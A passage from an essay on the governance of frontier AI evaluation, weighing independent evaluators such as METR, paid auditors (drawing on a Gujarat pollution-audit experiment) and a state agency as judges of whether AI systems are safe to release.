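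Even that role depends on what the company allows the evaluator to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the missing material, Anthropic declined to provide it. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, wrote to the committee on 4 December that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could have read the same evidence without publishing it.

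Paid auditors could examine many more companies, but the companies would be their customers. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators could certify themselves, and a developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the easiest audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would instead set standards and licensing requirements for evaluators.

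*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, which suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. A law could fund AI auditors the same way, with fees from developers. A judgement about misalignment is harder to recheck than a pollution reading, so the improvement might be smaller.

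A state agency is the only one of these judges that can have both legal authority and independence from the company's money. It can demand documents, keep them confidential and stop a release. But it may lack people who understand the systems, since AI companies can pay them much more. It also answers to politicians, who may want to help a national champion or hurt a company they dislike. An agency would therefore need outside evaluators to help it interpret the evidence, a published standard to apply, and a court that can quickly review its decisions.
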